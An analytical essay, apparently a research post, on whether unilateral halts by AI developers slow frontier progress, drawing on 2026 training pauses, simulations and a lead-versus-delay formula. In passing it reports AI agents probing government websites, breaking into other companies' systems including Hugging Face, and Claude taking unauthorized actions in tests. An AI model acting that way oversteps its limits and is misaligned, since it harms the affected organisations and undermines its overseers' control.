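In late June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would start blocking their requests on 9 July. It had never officially sold its models there, but developers had been reaching them through servers in other countries.

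Within a day or two, the Chinese AI developers Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu were offering these customers free use of their own models and help with moving. OpenAI had given two weeks' notice, so rivals began replacing its service before it withdrew. Some customers could keep using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, which Microsoft said would remain available to eligible companies in China.

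Developers who couldn't buy from Microsoft probably got worse models at first. Chinese models were cheaper than GPT-4o, OpenAI's best at the time, but generally less capable. Much of the gap closed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had been building models since before the cut-off, so R1 was probably not a response to it. There are no public counts of the requests that moved, so the share that was replaced can't be calculated.

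### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned companies, 2025

Anthropic did not sell in China either, but the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could still buy Claude. In September 2025 it barred any company more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, wherever the company operates. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps a twentieth of its sales, which were then running at about $5 billion a year.

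Zhipu again moved quickly, offering Claude's customers free use and a programming subscription at about a seventh of Anthropic's price. Several Chinese models accepted requests in Claude's format, so programmers could keep their tools and change only the model behind them. At the end of September Zhipu released GLM-4.6, which it said nearly matched the four-month-old Claude Sonnet 4 but was worse at programming than the latest Claude. These customers could replace the lost quantity almost at once, and the quality with a lag of a few months.

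Some users got round the ban, since a producer can't completely cut off customers it can't identify. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Hospira similarly could not keep its wholesalers from selling to prisons.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026

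In early 2026, while the US military was using Claude on its classified networks, the Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

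That evening, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks, and the company that makes Grok had agreed terms a few days earlier. On paper, rivals had replaced Anthropic within hours. By May the Pentagon had similar agreements with Google and several others.

The actual switch took longer. The military reportedly kept using Claude in its operations against Iran, which began the next day. The State Department moved its staff chatbot from Claude to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was nearly a year old, so some officials had a weaker tool for a time. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban, and in April an appeals court in Washington let a separate Pentagon decision against Anthropic stand.

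It is harder to tell whether the refusal prevented the uses Anthropic objected to. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and tightened the wording after critics called it loose. But the Pentagon needs only one supplier that will accept a given use, and it doesn't publish how it uses these models.

Lundbeck could refuse to sell to prisons and keep its hospital customers because prisons and hospitals were separate buyers. Anthropic faced a single buyer that rejected the partial offer, so it stood to lose the ordinary government work as well.

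### Four halts in training

OpenAI and Anthropic have announced four halts since the summer of 2026. Two of them involved reinforcement learning.

| Developer | When | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | A hacking incident in July, and signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks |
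| Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on unreleased models in higher-risk settings | Incidents during security tests |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models | Its AI agents had probed government websites |
| Anthropic | November to January, or longer | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no specific incident |

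OpenAI's August halt stopped only some of its work, but parts of the halt lasted longer than two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued throughout. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Many Astra workloads were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving its safety research first.

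Less is known about OpenAI's second halt, which lasted 11 days. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the company's second pause in three months.

Anthropic revealed its summer halt only after most of the work had restarted. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that some high-risk settings were still off, pending manual review or better monitoring. During the halt, the company installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the sealed environments where its models practise.

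In its latest halt, Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks. Amodei will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its researchers can still use them, so on its own this pause slows progress very little, but it keeps the newest models' outputs away from followers that learn by distillation. Claude models already on sale remain available.

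### Where the staff and computing power went

Almost everything these halts freed seems to have stayed inside the two companies. In the summer, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also put pretraining researchers on security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet certain security standards before it could return to its previous work.

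For the current delay, Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The move may slow the company more than the delay itself, because these people would otherwise have been improving its next models. Anthropic has given no date for their return.

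Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left OpenAI without its August pause. Several senior people, including the head of safety systems, had already left. If Freedman is right, a short halt can help a developer keep its know-how, even though a halt might be expected to drive away researchers who want to build new models.

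Neither company has disclosed how it used its chips in the meantime. They could have used them for reinforcement learning, experiments and paying customers, and there is no sign that any went to a rival. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader going by Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation and would now spend the time and compute on its later stages, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, since only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started the next pretraining run. Another reader replied that faking a pause would be a serious risk for the company, because an insider would probably expose it.

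The new safeguards could eventually delay OpenAI more than the two weeks without reinforcement learning, because even a small slowdown adds up if it is permanent. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. If all research compute were inference of this kind, researchers would get only 83% as much useful work from the same chips. By Tadepalli's formula, software progress would then be about 8% slower, a delay of roughly a month over a year. That is an upper limit, because much research compute goes to other things.

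Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and the rise may have had other causes.

### What rivals did meanwhile

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities got ahead of its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It reasoned in part that other developers might carry on during the pause. On 14 August it argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

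Anthropic's partial halt probably overlapped with OpenAI's, and the two companies had run into similar security problems in the same weeks. OpenAI's halt therefore doesn't show how a leading rival without such problems would have responded.

Anthropic still kept improving its models that summer. Two of the unreleased models in Kaplan's scores date from August and September, the months when OpenAI halted. OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers, since Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Astra reached the market that autumn.

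The halts might also lead rivals to slow down. Amodei argues that other companies copy responsible practices because they want the same recruits, and he asks new employees to tell the firms they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Events in 2026 fit this account only loosely. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on 12 September, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models eight days later, but gave its own agents' behaviour as the reason. No other developer seems to have matched Anthropic's delay in the first few days after the announcement.

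Test scores are too imprecise to show a delay of a couple of weeks, even though METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Training runs also take weeks or months to prepare, so a rival would hardly have had time to begin taking advantage of an 11-day halt.

All four halts were partial, and the longest is still under way. Both leaders have stayed at the frontier throughout, so there is no period without one of them to use as a comparison. The halts are good evidence that a developer can briefly stop some of its training without losing its staff, customers or place among the leaders, but we can't tell from them how much progress would be lost if it stopped for good.

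### Simulations of Anthropic's delay

Because there is so little to observe, the most specific estimates come from a simulation. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much Anthropic's measures would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

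The model predicts that the six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Even so, more than nine tenths of the delay disappears because Anthropic has not stopped its other research.

Progress also comes from better methods, and research on them continues while a training run is delayed. If that research makes training four times as efficient each year, a run delayed by six weeks, from November to January, gets about 17% more out of the same chips. The resulting model arrives later but is better. Anthropic mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks, and they still have the existing models.

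By the simulation's estimate, the same six weeks without pretraining set Anthropic back only a few days relative to its competitors. Amodei treats the six weeks as a large concession, "very substantial in a race" in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but that comparison would be fair only if the pause set Anthropic back by the full six weeks.

Anthropic's second measure is a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), sees it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*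 (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (for 60–90 days) | 126 days later |

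The figures in the first two columns are from Lifland, and those in the third are from Gould and Bostock. The two sets agree well, but they come from the same model, so any error in it would affect both.

A 14-day wait has a bigger effect than a six-week delay because Anthropic would repeat the wait with every new model, whereas the delay happens once. The wait also applies directly to research, which increasingly relies on AI models, and being 14 days out of date matters more as the models improve faster. Each wait makes the next model arrive later, so the losses build up.

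The delays build up more slowly than simple addition suggests. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer inadequate and assumes, optimistically in Häggström's view, that there will be six more generations of Claude before the critical point. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days if research stopped each time. The simulated delay is less than half of that, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

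Anthropic's promise probably has a smaller effect than the table indicates. Lifland assumed that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which those are. A company could also avoid much of the delay by improving its models in many small steps, none of which clearly counts as an advance.

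In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge limits on research compute to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a compute limit slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

None of these figures seems to account for how rivals would react. The simulation tool can include a Chinese developer as well as a leading American one, but the published estimates do not describe either one hiring the other's staff, copying its methods more slowly or pausing in turn. This hardly matters for the six-week delay, since losing two or three days would not change the order of companies that are months apart.

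A rival's pace matters more when one company keeps up a waiting period for years. Suppose Anthropic is the leader and reaches superintelligence 37 days late because of its 14-day waits. If a rival that was 30 days behind keeps its old pace, the rival gets there first, and the world gains 30 days instead of 37. If the rival was only ten days behind, the world gains ten days. If the rival adopts the same rule, both companies arrive about 37 days late.

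## Would a lasting stop by one leading developer slow frontier AI?

If a leading developer stopped training new models for good, the world's best models would keep improving because at least one close rival would carry on, but each improvement might come later. In this section, output therefore means progress at the frontier, which we can measure by the date when any developer first has a model with a given capability.

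### How long one stop would delay progress

Suppose the leader would reach some capability in week 52 and the runner-up in week 60. The leader is eight weeks ahead, so if it stops and nothing else changes, the capability arrives eight weeks late. But the stop also changes the runner-up's pace. The runner-up saves time if it can rent the leader's computing power and hire its staff. It loses time because it no longer has the leader's new ideas to read about, its new outputs to distil or a competitor just ahead of it. So

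delay = leader's lead − time rivals gain + time rivals lose

If the runner-up gains three weeks and loses two, it arrives in week 59, and the delay is 8 − 3 + 2 = 7 weeks. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the gain or the loss.

The lead is a fixed number of weeks here, but the rivals' gains and losses build up over time, so the change in their pace matters more relative to the lead when a capability is further off. A rival that is 60 weeks away saves three weeks by working about 5% faster. The same speedup would save six weeks on a capability 120 weeks away. If the loss doubles too, the delay is the 8-week lead, minus the 6 weeks gained, plus the 4 weeks lost, or 6 weeks.

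Rivals could gain enough to cancel the delay. Under Tadepalli's formula, a rival that raised its research compute by half would work about 20% faster, so it would need 50 weeks instead of 60. Gaining those ten weeks and losing two would leave no delay.

The delay depends on the lead the leader would have had when the capability arrived. That lead could be longer than today's if the leader's models speed up its own research more than its rivals' models speed up theirs. It could also have disappeared by then, since OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other within a year. If a developer has an even chance of being first by eight weeks and otherwise comes second, its stop removes four weeks of lead on average, and the delay is 4 − 3 + 2 = 3 weeks.

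A stop by the runner-up does little to delay the capability unless the leader stops too. If the leader keeps working, it still gets there at about week 52, or a week earlier if the runner-up's stop speeds it up by three weeks and slows it by two. If the leader has also stopped and a third developer would arrive in week 70, the runner-up's stop adds ten weeks to the delay.

### Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a lead

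Anthropic's commitment to pause, which it dropped in February 2026 (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), was less firm than it looked. Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop it if other developers did not make similar commitments, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the later change.

The version that replaced it, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If instead all competitors with such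 models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures or delay until it can.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Kaplan went further, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Under the formula, Kaplan's remark is right only if the delay is close to zero. But the policy treats a lead as time that Anthropic could use.

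The formula is a reason to base the length of a delay on the size of the lead. If a leader that is eight weeks ahead pauses for eight weeks and then resumes, the next capability arrives eight weeks late. A permanent stop would also delay it by eight weeks, less whatever time rivals gained from the leader's chips and staff. The permanent stop would cause a longer delay than the pause if the leader would otherwise have pulled further ahead, or if its stop persuaded others to stop.

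Anthropic's promise may seldom apply in practice. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of improvement. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The first condition is therefore close to holding, but the second is unlikely to hold while American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold.

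Anthropic can still pause without a lead, as it made clear in April. In the July version of the policy, it states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. The current delay in pretraining seems to be a choice of this kind.

### Saving the lead for later

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Against SURA* (October 2026) that careful companies should not stop alone. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which Alexander describes as stopping "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). His first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second is a pause among the most careful companies, according to a later reply reproduced in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace 2026).

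Alexander doubts that the world will agree on a pause, so he also wants a plan in case the race continues. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises that plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies would widen their lead and pause together just before AI becomes dangerously powerful. They would then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up.

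The best argument for this plan is that a week of delay may be worth more later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes the related point that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so extra time then would have taught researchers little about those risks. Researchers can learn much more, he says, from today's models. The AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late, when risks are higher and AI can do some of the safety research. A careful company that stopped now would use up its eight-week lead before it needed it.

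A lead may also make it easier for a developer to be cautious. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, that developers can afford costly safety measures only if they have some market power and are ahead of at least the trailing companies. On this argument, if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and all of them would take bigger risks. Thin margins may have similarly led makers of generic injectables to take bigger risks.

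But a company has to move fast to keep its lead, and this speeds up its rivals. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too. In the formula, a leader that stays in the race saves its rivals the two weeks they would have lost without it.

The plan also works only if there is a lead worth saving. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left by the time the company has the most capable AI it can control. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause.

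Buterin objects that a good rule should still work when everybody follows it, and that people on both sides of a conflict usually believe they are the good ones. Suppose the two leading developers each consider themselves the careful one, and each works 10% faster to widen its lead. The leader then takes about 47.3 weeks instead of 52, and the runner-up takes about 54.5 instead of 60. The capability arrives almost five weeks earlier, and the lead shrinks from eight weeks to just over seven.

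Alexander and Pace disagree about whether another developer in the race adds to the danger. Alexander compares a lone stop to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace imagines a world in which firing more than 100 warheads would cause human extinction, and a third country builds its own stockpile to get ahead of a hostile one. Alexander's comparison fits if rivals would reach the same capability at about the same time anyway, but Pace's fits better if the extra developer speeds everyone up.

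### Resuming if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks that Alexander argued against a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company announcing a halt on terms it chooses. The company could stop only its largest training runs, or also stop small-scale research on new capabilities. It would move its staff to alignment and products, and would resume if the halt did not lead others to pause.

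This design keeps the gain to rivals small because the staff and compute stay where they are. It also limits how far the company can fall behind. Suppose a developer halts for eight weeks to see whether others follow. There is a one-in-five chance that they will, and if they do, everyone stops for 26 weeks. The table leaves out the smaller gains and losses to rivals.

| Developer's lead | Delay if nobody follows | Average delay | Position on resuming if nobody follows |
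|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 11.6 weeks | Level with the runner-up |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 6.8 weeks | 6 weeks behind |
| None | 0 weeks | 5.2 weeks | 8 weeks behind |

The average delay comes mostly from the developer's lead when that lead is long, and mostly from the chance that others will follow when it is short. The invented one-in-five chance therefore matters most in a close race like the present one.

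The effect also depends on how much work the company stops, as Lifland's simulation of Anthropic's delay suggests. If a company stopped only its largest training runs, it would probably lose its lead much more slowly than if it stopped all its research on new capabilities, and the frontier would keep advancing in the meantime.

Alexander would instead ask each company to promise to stop if the others do. Irving denies that this promise is simply easier to get than a halt, because a company that made it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. Anthropic's summer 2026 halt supports this, since the company disclosed it only after most of the work had restarted. Irving's own plan has a similar weakness, because the company must judge whether others have really paused before it decides to resume.

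Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like that of employees. Using them would help with both plans, and he calls it the key step for checking that companies keep promises about their pace.

### A stop by all American developers

The AI Futures Project considers a slowdown ordered by the American government, which would cover all the leading American developers at once. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But it thinks Chinese companies learn so much from American ones that they would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The difference between that year and the current lead, also four to eight months, is its estimate of how much time followers lose without a leader.

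| Who stops | Lead (weeks) | Rivals gain | Rivals lose | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader, in the first example | 8 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| A leader with a four-week lead | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The leader, if a rival's research compute rises by half | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| A developer that is not ahead | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| All American developers | 17–35 | About 0 | 17–35 | About 52 |

Only the last row uses published estimates, though its gain is a guess that assumes export controls would keep most of the idle chips out of Chinese hands. The year is also how long China would need to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. Later capabilities would be delayed by at least that long, unless Chinese companies then progressed faster than the Americans would have.

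Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If the table is roughly right, a stop by one company would provide a small fraction of that time, and a stop by all the American developers would provide about a year.

The AI Futures Project has two replies to the worry that a pause would let China win. First, the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, so it could pause without necessarily losing its lead. Second, American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they race ahead, China may steal the results almost at once. If they slowed down while improving their security, they could even have a longer lead when AI surpasses human ability.

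### Facts that would settle the argument

The first is the size of the lead. Anthropic's policy and Alexander's plan both need a long one. CA23's figure of less than a month is a forecast, but test scores are too imprecise to rule it out. A short lead weakens the case for saving it. It also means a lone stop would delay the frontier very little, so Irving's plan would depend on others following.

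The American lead over China is clearer. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimates a somewhat shorter lead, but either would allow a much longer pause than any one American company could manage alone.

The second is what happens to the compute. The halts of 2026 seem to have released none to rivals, which supports Irving. A permanent stop would eventually release some, even if the company kept selling its existing models. Customers would leave as those models fell behind, and the company would have to give up its rented chips as its revenue fell. A rival could put many of them to use within weeks, as Anthropic did with SpaceX's. Rivals would therefore gain almost nothing at first and more as the halt went on. A developer could prevent much of that gain by resuming after a few months,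 which is a good reason to prefer a conditional halt to a permanent one.

Anthropic claims that a halt would leave careful developers unable to do safety research. Loss of income seems unlikely to have that effect within a few months, when the company would still be selling a nearly current model, but it plausibly could after a few years.

The third is how much followers depend on the leader. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that they depend heavily on American developers, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. It also applies only if all the leaders stop, because followers could still learn from any leader that continued. The research-race models suggest that rivals would lose some time for a different reason, which is that progress slows when a competitor drops out.

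### Would others stop too?

The fourth disputed fact is whether a halt changes what other companies and governments do. It matters more than the others if leads are short, and it is the hardest to predict.

By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns in February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

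In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by continuing to race, whatever the others do. If one developer stops, no one follows, because its stop makes racing more attractive to the rest. The signers describe a more hopeful situation, in which they would like to slow down if the others did too. Economists call this an assurance game, and in it a credible first stop can lead others to stop. But there are at least five large American developers and several Chinese ones, and a single one that prefers to race can undo an agreement to slow down.

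So far, no developer has clearly followed a competitor's halt, but evidence of danger has influenced companies. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for calling for a slower pace, and asked every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. A developer that stops is therefore more likely to persuade others if it publishes what alarmed it, so that they can look for the same problem in their own models. It would have to do so without revealing methods that would help competitors move faster.

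Governments may be easier to influence than competitors, because they don't lose market share by acting. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and later that month the White House advocated similar steps across the industry in an accord with AI companies. The July incident may have prompted both, since it had alarmed Washington as well. Letting in evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping its research.

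The European Union's controls on execution drugs, which followed action by Hospira and Lundbeck, are a poor guide to what governments would do about AI. European governments already opposed the death penalty, and European companies had little to lose by giving up sales to prisons. Neither condition holds for AI. Amodei, for example, thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

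The AI Futures Project suggests that China's government might copy American limits because it also wants AI development to go safely, which could lead to an explicit agreement. The project doesn't give a probability. If China didn't copy the limits, its companies would have an opportunity to take the lead.

A company that stops may also lose influence over other developers. Amodei thinks a company can do more to improve other companies' safety practices when it is in the lead. But he adds that a company that is behind can still do this to some extent, and Mowshowitz takes that as a reason not to race for first place. Neither has shown how much influence a company would keep once its models were a year out of date.

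Anthropic's current delay will provide some evidence. If another leading developer delays training by January without having had an incident of its own, it will be the first to follow a competitor's example.
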